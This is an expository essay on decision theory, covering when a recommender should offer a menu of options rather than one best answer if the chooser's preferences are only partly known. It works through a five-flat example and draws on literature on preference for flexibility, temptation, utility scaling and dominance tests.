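# Offering a menu of options instead of one best answer when preferences are only partly known

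## What is being decided, and what is only partly known?

Advising on a decision requires knowing what the alternatives are like and what the person who must live with the result cares about. Often no one person knows both. A letting agent has the rent, floor area and travel time of every flat on file. His client knows how much a long commute wears her down and what she would give up for a second bedroom, but she has told him only a little of this. The agent can name the flat that probably suits her best, or he can show her the details of three or four and let her pick. A route planner faces the same decision, and so does a doctor with several treatment plans that have different side effects. Researchers in decision theory, operations research, economics and recommender system design all study this problem, usually under different names.

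The *chooser* is the person whose preferences count and who makes the choice. An *option* is one thing she could choose, such as a flat, a plan or a policy. A *menu* is a set of options, with their evaluations, from which she picks. The *recommender* is the adviser or program that draws up the menu or names a single option.

### Five flats and one unknown number

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give these ideas a formal shape and work them through on an example with five options and two features. They leave the features unnamed. Here the options can be flats, the first feature closeness to work and the second space, each on a scale where more is better. The chooser's utility for an option x is

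u(x; w1) = w1 · (first feature) + (1 − w1) · (second feature).

The number w1, between 0 and 1, is her *preference weight* on closeness, and the weight on space is 1 − w1. With more features there are more weights, and w stands for the whole list. The table gives each flat's features and its utility at four values of w1.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | w1 = 0.1 | w1 = 0.3 | w1 = 0.6 | w1 = 0.9 |
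|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.647 | 0.581 | 0.482 | 0.383 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.270 | 0.410 | 0.620 | 0.830 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| x4 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| x5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.480 |

Each option's utility is a straight line in w1, so the best option changes where two lines cross. At w1 = 0 only space matters, and x3 is best. It remains best until w1 = 1/6, where 0.75 − 0.75w1 equals 0.68 − 0.33w1. Then x1 is best up to about 0.466, x2 from there to 2/3, and x4 above 2/3. The fifth flat, x5, is never best. It comes closest where the lines for x1 and x2 cross, about 0.13 below them.

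The agent does not know w1. His *belief*, meaning what he does know about it, is either a probability distribution over the possible weights or only the set of weights that nothing has ruled out. In the second case, if the client has said that closeness matters more to her than space, the agent knows that w1 is above 0.5 but has no grounds for calling one value in that range likelier than another.

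A probability distribution lets him compute the *expected utility* of an option, which is its utility averaged over the belief:

EU(x) = ∫ u(x; w) P(w) dw.

Suppose he thinks w1 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Then x2 has the highest expected utility at 0.620, compared with 0.600 for x4 and 0.482 for x1. (These are the figures in the 0.6 column, because utility is linear in the weight and the average weight is 0.6.) But x2 is not the best flat in either case. The client would prefer x1 if w1 is 0.3 and x4 if it is 0.9, so a menu may be useful in cases like this.

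*Regret* measures what she loses. It is the utility of the best option under the true weights, minus the utility of the option she gets:

R(x; w) = max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w).

If the true w1 is 0.9, the best flat is x4, with a utility of 0.9, so her regret is 0.517 if she ends up in x1 and 0.07 if she ends up in x2. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the option with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret, because the first term, the utility of the best option, is the same whichever x the recommender names, and only the second term can affect the ranking. If the belief is only a set of possible weights, with no probabilities attached, the recommender cannot average over them and has to reason about the largest regret that could arise.

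The *Pareto set*, which is defined without weights, contains every option that the chooser cannot improve on in one feature without losing in another. All five flats belong to it. In the order x3, x1, x5, x2, x4, each flat is closer to work but smaller than the one before, so any swap gives something up. The set includes x5 even though no value of w1 makes it the best.

### Three senses of "partly known"

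The formula treats w1 as a fixed number that the agent doesn't know. In this simplest case of partly known preferences, the chooser has settled preferences, but the recommender doesn't fully know them. Viappiani and Boutilier make the same assumption. In their model, a "true" utility function governs both what a user picks and how she answers questions, and the obstacle to learning it is the time and mental effort she would need to answer enough questions to reveal it fully.

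When information is missing in this way, the recommender must withhold judgement on some comparisons. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) gives an example with three criteria. An adviser knows only that someone prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) to one scoring (0, 4, 0), and he assumes that a criterion on which two options tie never affects how they compare. He can then infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), since only the tied score has changed. He can infer nothing about how she compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). She may still have a firm view, which one more question would reveal.

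It is less clear what an answer reveals when the chooser had no firm view before being asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that people often form a preference as they express it. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players compared two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24; the second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but about 88% set a higher minimum selling price for the second, including 87% of those who had chosen the first. Economists who suspected an artefact repeated such experiments with stronger incentives and tighter controls, and the reversals persisted.

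A study by Tversky and colleagues, which Cailloux and Destercke describe, is closer to the flats example because it concerns how much weight people give to one attribute against another. One programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and a second would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they saw one programme in full and the other with a figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases. A recommender that estimated the weight on cleanliness from matching answers would therefore get a much lower figure than one that estimated it from choices, and the data give no grounds for treating either estimate as the true one.

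How far this undermines the idea of a true weight is debatable. Slovic also reports that two teams eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently become consistent with enough practice, but somebody renting a flat gets very little. Viappiani and Boutilier accept the evidence that people construct some of their preferences, and call the utility model a "methodological convenience", but argue that a recommender needs ways to uncover preferences whether people construct or merely reveal them. That is a fair answer if a preference, once formed, stays stable long enough to measure. It is weaker when the menu helps form the preference, because the weights that define the renter's regret may not exist until she has seen the options.

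*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) models a decision-maker with a set of utility functions. One interpretation it offers is that she is unsure of her own future tastes, and each function represents a taste she might turn out to have. This set has the same form as the agent's set of possible weights, but here the client shares the agent's ignorance, so questions put to her now may have no answer yet.

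A third possibility is that the preferences are fully formed but still do not rank every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents the standard case, due to the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better than the other. According to the *small improvement argument*, the two careers are not equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one, and to many people it does not.

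The five flats can show the same pattern. Suppose the client's priorities are only definite enough to place w1 between 0.4 and 0.6, and she counts one flat as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every weight in that range. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) uses a general form of this unanimity rule to represent incomplete preferences. At 0.4, x1 beats x2 by 0.548 to 0.480, but at 0.6 it loses by 0.482 to 0.620, so she ranks neither above the other. Suppose x1 then improves by 0.01 on both features. The new flat beats the old x1 at every weight, but it still beats x2 at 0.4 and loses to it at 0.6. As with the lawyer's pay, she still ranks neither option above the other after the improvement.

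Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some hold that one career is better but we don't know which. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". On their view, one option is better than, worse than or equally as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". A recommender need not settle the dispute, but it affects whether further questions are worth asking. They might help if the trouble is ignorance, but not if the preferences themselves have gaps. Cailloux and Destercke use a toy rule to show how a gap can remain even with full information. The rule puts one option above another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria, unless it falls short by 2 or more on any criterion. Between (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), the second option does better on two criteria but falls too far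 short on the third, and the first does better on only one. The two remain unranked even though every detail of the rule is known.

These cases can look alike from the outside, because in each the client hesitates. Cailloux and Destercke mention a test proposed by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which would count two options as incomparable for a person if she is willing to pay a small amount to postpone the decision. The test separates hesitation from indifference, since nobody should pay to delay a choice between things she values equally. It does not obviously separate a lasting gap from a preference that is still forming, because a client who expects to know what she prefers by next week also has good reason to pay for the delay.

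### Before, after or during the search

How well the chooser's preferences are known affects when a recommender can sensibly use them, and the literature on optimisation with several objectives classifies methods by when they do so. In *a priori* methods, the client states her preferences first. She says that w1 is 0.6, and the program maximises the weighted sum and returns x2. Geiger (2008) observes in *Proposition of the Interactive Pareto Iterated Local Search Procedure* that this is straightforward if she can supply the number, but that often she cannot, and that some people dislike receiving a single computed answer with no choice left to make. In *a posteriori* methods, the program first computes the Pareto set, or an approximation to it, and the client then picks from the result. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) call this a canonical approach in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions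 in Multiobjective Optimization*. It works well with five flats, but with five objectives the set can run to hundreds of options, according to Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*. *Interactive* methods alternate between computing options and asking about preferences. The program shows x1 and x2, the client prefers x2, the program infers that w1 is at least 0.466, and the search continues among flats that do well in that range. She reveals her preferences gradually and sees far fewer options, but she has to be present throughout, and the computation has to be fast enough not to keep her waiting.

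Osika and colleagues think that choosing afterwards or along the way is usual, partly because of evidence that people work out their preferences at the moment of choice, and partly because preferences about hard problems can't be stated in advance. One of their examples is the release of water from four reservoirs in the Nile basin, month by month over twenty years, where Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia want different things from the river. Few people could say beforehand how many units of hydropower should offset a unit of water shortage. *ParetoChat* (2026) likewise recommends interactive methods, in which the decision-maker learns about the feasible trade-offs, but adds that these methods still assume the decision-maker can give stable answers in the form the method requires.

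*Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) takes the opposite side. It favours modelling preferences before the optimisation, and doubts that an ordering built without them can identify the option that best serves the people concerned, even if they apply their preferences to it later. The objection has little force against a complete Pareto set, which always contains a best option for the chooser so long as the listed features are the ones she cares about and she wants more of each. It has more force when somebody shortens the set to a handful. A program that cuts five flats to two without using the client's weights may well drop the one she would have taken. A recommender that offers a short menu therefore has to use what it knows of her preferences before she sees any options, and leave her to settle the rest by choosing.

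## Why can a menu be worth more than the best single option?

In the earlier case where w1 was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the best single flat was x2, with an expected utility of 0.620. Suppose the agent instead shows the client x1 and x4, and she knows her own weight. She picks the flat that suits her weight, for a utility of 0.581 or 0.900, which averages about 0.74. The menu beats x2 by 0.12, even though each flat on it has a lower expected utility than x2 and the agent has learned nothing new. The gain comes from leaving the final choice to the client, who knows the weight that the agent is unsure of.

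### The inequality

The *expected utility of selection*, or EUS, is the average utility of whatever the chooser will pick from a menu. If she always picks the option she likes best, the EUS of a menu S is

EUS(S) = ∫ max over x in S of u(x; w) P(w) dw.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this measure to judge sets of actions suggested to people who want to overturn an unfavourable automated decision.

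A menu's EUS is never below the expected utility of any option in it. To see why, take any option y in S. Under any weights w, the best option in S is at least as good as y, because y is itself in S:

max over x in S of u(x; w) ≥ u(y; w).

Averaging both sides over the belief keeps the inequality, so EUS(S) ≥ EU(y). This holds for every y in the menu, including the one with the highest expected utility, and therefore

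EUS(S) ≥ max over y in S of EU(y).

The two sides are equal exactly when, under the agent's belief about the weights, a single option is the best in the menu with probability one. To see why, suppose the sides are equal and y has the highest expected utility. Then the gap between the utility of the best option at each weight and y's utility averages to zero. Since the gap is never negative, it must be zero with probability one. For instance, if the agent is sure only that w1 lies between 0.5 and 0.65, x2 is the best flat throughout that range, so showing the other four adds nothing.

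The inequality compares a menu only with its own members, so a menu that leaves out the best single option can do worse than that option. The recommender can always avoid this by starting with the best single option and adding others, so the best menu of any given size is at least as good as that option.

### The five flats again

Now suppose the agent thinks every value of w1 from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average weight is 0.5, and x2 has the highest expected utility at 0.550, ahead of x1 at 0.515 and x4 at 0.500. For the pair x1 and x4, the two utility lines cross at w1 = 0.68/1.33, or about 0.511. The client takes x1 below that point and x4 above it, so the pair is worth

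∫ from 0 to 0.511 of (0.68 − 0.33w1) dw1 + ∫ from 0.511 to 1 of w1 dw1 ≈ 0.305 + 0.369 = 0.674.

The same calculation gives the value of other menus.

| Menu | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|
| x1, x3 | 0.521 |
| x2 alone | 0.550 |
| x1, x2 | 0.662 |
| x1, x4 | 0.674 |
| x1, x3, x4 | 0.680 |
| all five | 0.684 |

Offering all five flats improves on offering x2 alone by about 0.134, which is also the expected regret of x2. Offering only x1 and x4 improves on x2 alone by about 0.124, or about 92% of the possible gain.

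This is the best pair, and it does not include x2. If the agent replaced x4 with x2, the client would gain about 0.005 on average from the cases where her weight falls between 0.466 and 2/3, and lose about 0.017 from the cases where it is above 2/3. A compromise like x2 is valuable when a single flat has to serve every possible weight, but it matters less on a menu, because the client can choose the option that suits her own weight. x2 is not in the best menu of three either.

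### What a taste for longer menus reveals

The EUS formula derives the value of a menu from a belief about preferences. Economists have also worked in the opposite direction, asking what view of her future tastes would explain how a person ranks menus. Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) studies someone who picks a set of options now and a single option from it later. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) explains his idea with a diner who commits today to the menu she will order dinner from in several months. If she knew exactly what she would want that evening, she would judge each menu by its best dish, so she could not rank a menu of fish and steak above both fish alone and steak alone. Someone who does rank it above both must be unsure which dish she will want.

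Kreps assumed that the chooser can rank all menus consistently, and added two axioms. Under the first, a menu is at least as good as any of its subsets. Under the second, if adding some options to a menu makes it no better, adding them after other options have been added makes it no better either. In the flats example, adding x5 to a menu of x1 and x2 makes it no better, because at every weight x1 or x2 is better than x5. Adding x5 still makes the menu no better once x3 is on it.

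Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking obeys these axioms, over a finite set of options, ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes s, each with its own utility function U, and scored a menu A by

V(A) = sum over s of [max over b in A of U(b, s)].

This has the same form as EUS, with a sum over equally likely tastes in place of the integral over weights. Kreps's diner doesn't yet know her own tastes, whereas the renter may know hers perfectly well and the agent is unsure of them. The formula fits both cases because the diner and the renter each know what they want by the time they choose. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) extended the analysis to people who do not know which menu they will face, as when another tenant may take one of the flats before the renter decides.

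However, Kreps's list of tastes is not unique. Dekel and colleagues describe a person with three options, a, b and c, who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two quite different lists of tastes produce this ranking.

| Option | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

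With tastes 1 to 3, any single option scores 4, any pair scores 5 and all three together score 6. With tastes 4 to 6, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank the menus the same way, even though she is always indifferent between two of the options in the first set and never in the second.

To tell such lists apart, Dekel and colleagues let menus contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers option a and a coin toss between b and c, and we add a coin toss between a and b. The menu's score stays at 5 with tastes 1 to 3 but rises from 4.5 to 5 with tastes 4 to 6, so the person's reaction to the extra coin toss shows which list fits her. They prove that the list is essentially unique if each future taste obeys the rules of expected utility. Those rules make indifference curves over lotteries straight lines, so if one list contained a taste that another lacked, we could construct two menus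 that were equally good for every taste except that one. A person with the first list would prefer one of the menus, while a person with the second would be indifferent.

This may ask too much of people. *Rationalizability of menu preferences* points out that a person must now rank menus of lotteries, which is harder than ranking menus of outcomes. But Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, shows that the basic lottery framework places no further restrictions on how people rank menus without lotteries, although adding more axioms can change this.

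Dekel and colleagues also dropped Kreps's first axiom, so a person may prefer a shorter menu. In the additive version of their model, some tastes then count negatively. These are tastes she expects she might have and would rather not be able to satisfy. Because the menus contain lotteries, an observer can tell from her rankings which tastes make her want more options and which make her want to commit herself. Without lotteries, the same taste could count positively in one list of tastes and negatively in another, and an observer could not tell from any ranking of menus which list was right.

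### Knowing one's preferences in time

The menu of x1 and x4 has an expected utility of 0.674 only if the client knows her preferences when she picks. If she knows no more about her weight than the agent does, her best choice from the menu is x1, with an expected utility of 0.515. That is 0.035 less than the 0.550 she would get if the agent offered only x2.

But she doesn't need to know much. Suppose she knows only which of the two features matters more to her. If it is space, her average weight on closeness is 0.25, and x1 gives her 0.598. If it is closeness, the average weight is 0.75, and x4 gives her 0.750. The mean of the two is again 0.674 to three decimals, because x1 and x4 cross so close to 0.5. Knowing only this, she would still pick x1 or x4 if she saw all five flats, so she gains nothing from the other three. The self-knowledge needed to choose well from a menu depends on where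 its options cross, and is greater when the menu has many options that differ only slightly.

In Kreps's setting she must also foresee the tastes she may have later, or she will choose the wrong menu. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, model a person's ranking of menus together with her later choices from them. They identify the conditions under which she anticipates those choices correctly and those under which she overlooks some of her future tastes. A letting agent can make a similar mistake for a client. If he rules out weights above 0.6, he has no reason to show x4, and a client whose weight is 0.9 gets a worse option.

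The formula also assumes that choosing takes no effort and that the client makes no mistakes. Offering x1 and x4 gains 0.124 units of utility over x2, so if the effort of comparing the two flats lowers her utility by more than that, she would be better off being told to take x2. Going from two flats to five adds only about 0.01, which a little extra effort could cancel. Mistakes also reduce the gain. If she took the worse of x1 and x4 about 37% of the time, whatever her weight, the pair would be worth no more than x2.

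### When an extra option does harm

Under Kreps's first axiom, a longer menu can never be worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a person who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by noon. She may prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both, even if she would order the vegetarian dish at either, because resisting the hamburger is unpleasant. Their model replaces Kreps's axiom with *Set Betweenness*: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. Together with versions of the usual axioms of expected utility theory, this is equivalent to valuing menus by

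U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is the value of an option when nothing else is available, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 6 and v = 3. On a menu with both, she still picks the vegetarian dish, since 10 is more than 6 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7. If the hamburger's v rises to 5, she picks the hamburger, since 6 + 5 is more than 10, and the menu is worth 6, the same as the hamburger alone.

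A renter who has settled on a budget might ask the agent not to show her anything above it, for the same reason. Whether agreeing helps her depends on whose judgement counts. In the economist Robert Strotz's earlier approach, the person's preferences change between morning and noon, so removing an option helps her earlier self at the expense of her later one. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, and she is unambiguously better off without the hamburger.

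In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting option on a menu does harm, so adding a weaker temptation makes the menu no worse. Dekel and colleagues gave the counterexample of someone who might crave something sweet or something salty. That person could cope with a healthy snack and either a sweet or a salty one, yet find a menu of all three worse than either pair. The model's Set Betweenness axiom rules this out. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptation may build up as menus grow, and say they left such cases out to keep their model close to the standard one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom is too narrow an account of temptation. If temptations add up, a recommender cannot assume that a menu with one tempting option is safe to lengthen.

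Besides temptation, the 2001 paper mentions that people may want fewer options because large sets are hard to analyse, or because limiting their own choices gives them a strategic advantage. None of these reasons obviously applies when somebody compares five ordinary flats, but the EUS formula cannot account for any of them.

### One scale for different preferences

The agent computes an expected utility by averaging utilities under different possible weights, which makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing under each weight. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls this average "expected expected utility" because it covers uncertain preferences as well as uncertain outcomes. He warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how one represents the utility function, and examines when they are still sensible.

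The flats example shows how serious this can be. Its weights add up to one only by convention. The agent could instead measure utility in units of closeness, by dividing the utilities at each weight by w1, or in units of space, by dividing by 1 − w1. Neither change affects how the client would rank the flats, or lotteries over them, at any given weight. The table shows the average utilities of the three leading flats when w1 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9.

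| Scale | x1 | x2 | x4 | Best single flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to one | 0.482 | 0.620 | 0.600 | x2 |
| Units of closeness | 1.181 | 1.144 | 1.000 | x1 |
| Units of space | 2.330 | 4.443 | 4.714 | x4 |

Each convention picks a different flat, and keeping utilities within a fixed range does not solve this problem. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which models how a system should question a user about her preferences, assumes "for convenience" that utilities lie between 0 and 1. All the utilities in the first row's calculation are already in that range, and they would still be in it if the agent halved the ones at w1 = 0.3.

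The central inequality holds under any such rescaling of the utilities, because under each weight the best flat on the menu is still at least as good as any other flat on it. It also remains true that no menu does better than x1 and x4 under this two-point belief, since that menu contains the best flat for each weight. The size of the gain, including the 92% in the earlier example, does depend on the scale, as does any comparison in which one menu does better under some weights and worse under others.

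The agent also cannot recover the right scale from how someone ranks menus. Sadowski (2013) explains why in *Contingent preference for flexibility*. In a sum like Kreps's, each taste contributes its probability multiplied by its utility, so halving a taste's probability relative to the others and doubling its utilities leaves the ranking of menus unchanged. A client who insists on keeping x4 on the menu might think she will quite likely care most about closeness, or she might think this unlikely but expect it to matter a great deal if it happens.

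An observer needs more information to separate the two. Dekel and colleagues suggest using something whose value does not vary with taste, such as money. If an extra pound of rent matters equally to the client however much she turns out to value closeness, the agent can express all the utilities in pounds and average them. The second row of the table would be right if closeness had this fixed value and only the value of space were uncertain.

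Sadowski uses public events instead. In his example, a retailer signs a contract that lets her choose tomorrow how much stock to order. Only she will see whether demand is high or low, but everyone will see whether consumer confidence is high or low, and high confidence makes high demand more likely. An observer can see how she trades off a better menu under high confidence against a better one under low confidence, and work out how much more likely she thinks each level of demand is under high confidence than under low. Suppose her choices imply that high demand is three times as likely under high confidence, and low demand half as likely. Then the probability of high demand must be 0.6 under high confidence and 0.2 under low, because no other pair fits both ratios. The method requires known probabilities for the public events, and enough different events to separate all the tastes.

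Ahn and Sarver identify both the probabilities of a person's tastes and the relative size of her utilities without using public events. They combine her ranking of menus with how often she later picks each option. These frequencies can be observed for someone who orders lunch every day, but a letting agent usually sees a client choose only once.

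## Which options can be ruled out before the menu is drawn up?

An agent who has only a set of possible weights, W, with no probabilities attached, can rule out some flats without making the client worse off. One way is to keep only the *undominated* options, removing any flat that another single flat dominates. A flat dominates another if it does at least as well under every weight in W and better under at least one. The other way is to keep only the *potentially optimal* options, each of which is best under at least one weight in W. When the agent knows nothing about w1, the two methods give different results for only one of the five flats, x5.

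### Testing for dominance and potential optimality

To check whether y dominates x, the agent computes the smallest and largest values of u(y; w) − u(x; w) over W. If the smallest is at least zero and the largest is above zero, y dominates x. When utility is linear in the weights and linear inequalities define W, each calculation is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly even with many weights. The extremes lie at the corners of W, so with a single weight the agent only has to check the two ends of its range. At w1 = 1, x5 scores 0.5, more than x1 or x3. At w1 = 0, it scores 0.3, more than x2 or x4. Every other flat therefore scores lower than x5 at one of these weights, so none dominates it.

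Checking the corners is not enough for potential optimality, because an option may be best only in the middle of the range, as x1 and x2 are. The agent looks instead for the weight at which x has its largest lead, d, over the best of the other options:

maximise d, choosing w in W, subject to u(x; w) − u(y; w) ≥ d for every other option y.

This too is a linear program, and x is potentially optimal if the largest d is zero or more.

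| Option | Largest lead d | Value of w1 where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.089 | 0.379 |
| x2 | 0.047 | 0.511 |
| x3 | 0.070 | 0 |
| x4 | 0.100 | 1 |
| x5 | −0.133 | 0.466 |

Only x5 fails, because at every value of w1 at least one of x1 and x2 is better. x1 is better where w1 is below about 0.717, and x2 where w1 is above 0.2. x5 still passes the dominance test because no single flat is better at every weight.

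A fair coin toss between x1 and x2 is better than x5 at every weight in W, with average features of 0.625 and 0.44 against 0.5 and 0.3. Linear programming duality generalizes this result. If W is convex, an option fails the test for potential optimality exactly when some lottery over the other options has a higher expected utility at every weight in W. The best lottery against x5 chooses x1 with probability 0.485 and x2 with probability 0.515. It beats x5 by 0.133 at every weight, which is the figure in the table with its sign reversed.

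The two tests are easy to confuse. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, give two conditions for potential optimality and call them equivalent. The first in effect requires that no single alternative dominates the option, and the second requires that no combination of alternatives does either. Option x5 meets the first condition but fails the second, so a program that checked only the first would keep it.

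Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, addresses both questions, along with the preliminary question of whether any utility function is consistent with the client's statements. He works with additive and multiplicative utility functions whose scaling constants are unknown, and applies the analysis to a well-known study of where to build a nuclear plant. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for both tests when the information about the weights consists of arbitrary linear constraints.

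### How partial statements shorten the list

Suppose the client says that closeness matters at least as much to her as space. The agent adds the constraint w1 ≥ 0.5 and reruns the tests. Option x2 now dominates x1, x3 and x5, and only x2 and x4 remain. The table shows the effect of this and some other statements, each taken alone.

| What the client says | Weights left | Potentially optimal flats |
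|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| Space matters at least as much as closeness | 0 to 0.5 | x1, x2, x3 |
| She would take a flat with features (0.8, 0.3) over one with (0.4, 0.6) | 0.429 to 1 | x1, x2, x4 |
| Closeness matters at least as much as space | 0.5 to 1 | x2, x4 |
| Closeness matters at least twice as much as space | 0.667 to 1 | x4, with x2 tied at 0.667 |

Decision analysts call methods that keep such statements as constraints, without requiring exact weights, *preference programming*. The agent has to interpret the statements carefully because the weights depend on how it has scaled the features. "Closeness matters more" puts w1 above 0.5 only if the client means that she would give up one unit of space on the agent's scale for one unit of closeness. She may have meant only that she hates commuting. If her true w1 is 0.4, the agent has removed x1, the best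 flat for her, and she loses 0.068 by taking x2.

The third statement in the table avoids this problem because it compares two whole flats, neither of which has to be on the agent's list. Ha and Haddawy recommend such comparisons partly because they are easier to make. Most people can say which of two films they preferred, but would struggle to say how much they care about the costume designer. Comparisons also work for utility functions in which the value of one attribute depends on the others. Ha and Haddawy's function has 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients for n attributes, or 1,023 for ten, which is too many to ask about one by one. But the utility is linear in those coefficients, so each comparison still adds one linear constraint and the tests work as before.

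*Robust ordinal regression* considers every utility function that fits a client's comparisons. As Viappiani and Boutilier describe it, one option is *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under all of these functions, and *possibly preferred* if it is at least as good under at least one. With w1 at 0.5 or more, x2 is necessarily preferred to x1, while x2 and x4 are each possibly preferred to the other. The same smallest and largest differences determine whether each relation holds. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding in a new seven-valued logic* (2024) uses them to classify the claim that one student is at least as good as another. The claim is true if the smallest difference is zero or more, false if the largest is below zero, and unknown otherwise.

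Further statements can only add necessary preferences and remove possible ones. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) proves a version of this for strict comparisons, showing that a preference that follows from some of a person's statements still follows when she adds more. An agent can therefore discard a flat early and never have to bring it back, as long as all the statements are correct.

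But people sometimes contradict themselves, and then no weights fit everything they have said. Ha and Haddawy call deciding which statement to drop an open problem. Viappiani and Boutilier describe an older method, UTA, that avoids this choice. It allows a utility function to violate each statement by some amount and looks for the function with the smallest total violation. UTA always returns an answer, but the agent can no longer promise that the best option wasn't among those he removed.

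The last row of the table shows that a tie can make a dominated option potentially optimal. When w1 is at least 2/3, x4 dominates x2, but x2 still ties for first place at exactly 2/3. Toffano and Wilson (2022), in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, exclude such options by keeping only the *possibly strictly optimal* ones, each of which is the sole best option at some weight. They prove that if utility is linear in the weights, W is convex and no two options are equal at every weight, the options kept form the unique smallest menu that is as good for the client as the full list, whatever her weights. For w1 between 0 and 1, this menu is x1, x2, x3 and x4.

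### Whether to show x5

If a client knows her own weight, x5 adds nothing to a menu that already includes one of the two roomiest flats (x1 or x3) and one of the two closest (x2 or x4), such as a menu of x1 and x2. This holds even if another tenant takes some of the flats before she decides, as long as one of each kind is left.

The agent can also rule out x5. Suppose he asks her to choose between x5 and x2. If she picks x2, her weight is at least 0.2 and x2 dominates x5. If she picks x5, her weight is at most 0.2 and x1 dominates x5. He can remove x5 after either answer, so he might as well remove it before asking.

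The agent removes x5 even though, if every weight is equally likely, its expected utility is 0.400, higher than the 0.375 of x3, which he keeps. He keeps x3 because some clients would like it best, whereas x5 is nobody's favourite. If he had to name a single flat, x5 would be the minimax-regret choice, so whether to remove it depends on whether the client will make the final choice.

Toffano and Wilson apply the same reasoning to whole groups of options. Someone planning a weekend away might compare the hotels in Paris with those in Lisbon. If, at every possible weight, the best hotel in Paris is at least as good for her as the best in Lisbon, she can rule out Lisbon, even if no single Paris hotel beats all the Lisbon ones at every weight.

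### Uncertain probabilities instead of uncertain preferences

Options like x5 also occur when the unknown quantity is a probability. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and six decisions whose gains depend on the toss.

| Decision | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
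| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 |

The mathematics is the same as for the flats, because the expected gain of each decision is linear in the chance of heads, just as the utility of each flat is linear in w1. *Maximality* keeps a decision unless a single other decision has a higher expected gain at every chance in the range, which leaves decisions 1, 2, 3 and 5. *E-admissibility*, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps only decisions that have the highest expected gain at some chance in the range, which leaves 1, 2 and 3.

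Decision 5 is the counterpart of x5. Troffaes points out that taking decision 2 with probability 20% and decision 3 with probability 80% gives an expected gain of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, and concludes that perhaps nobody should count decision 5 as optimal. No mixture can beat an E-admissible decision in this way. The two criteria agree if mixtures are available as decisions, or if there are only two decisions.

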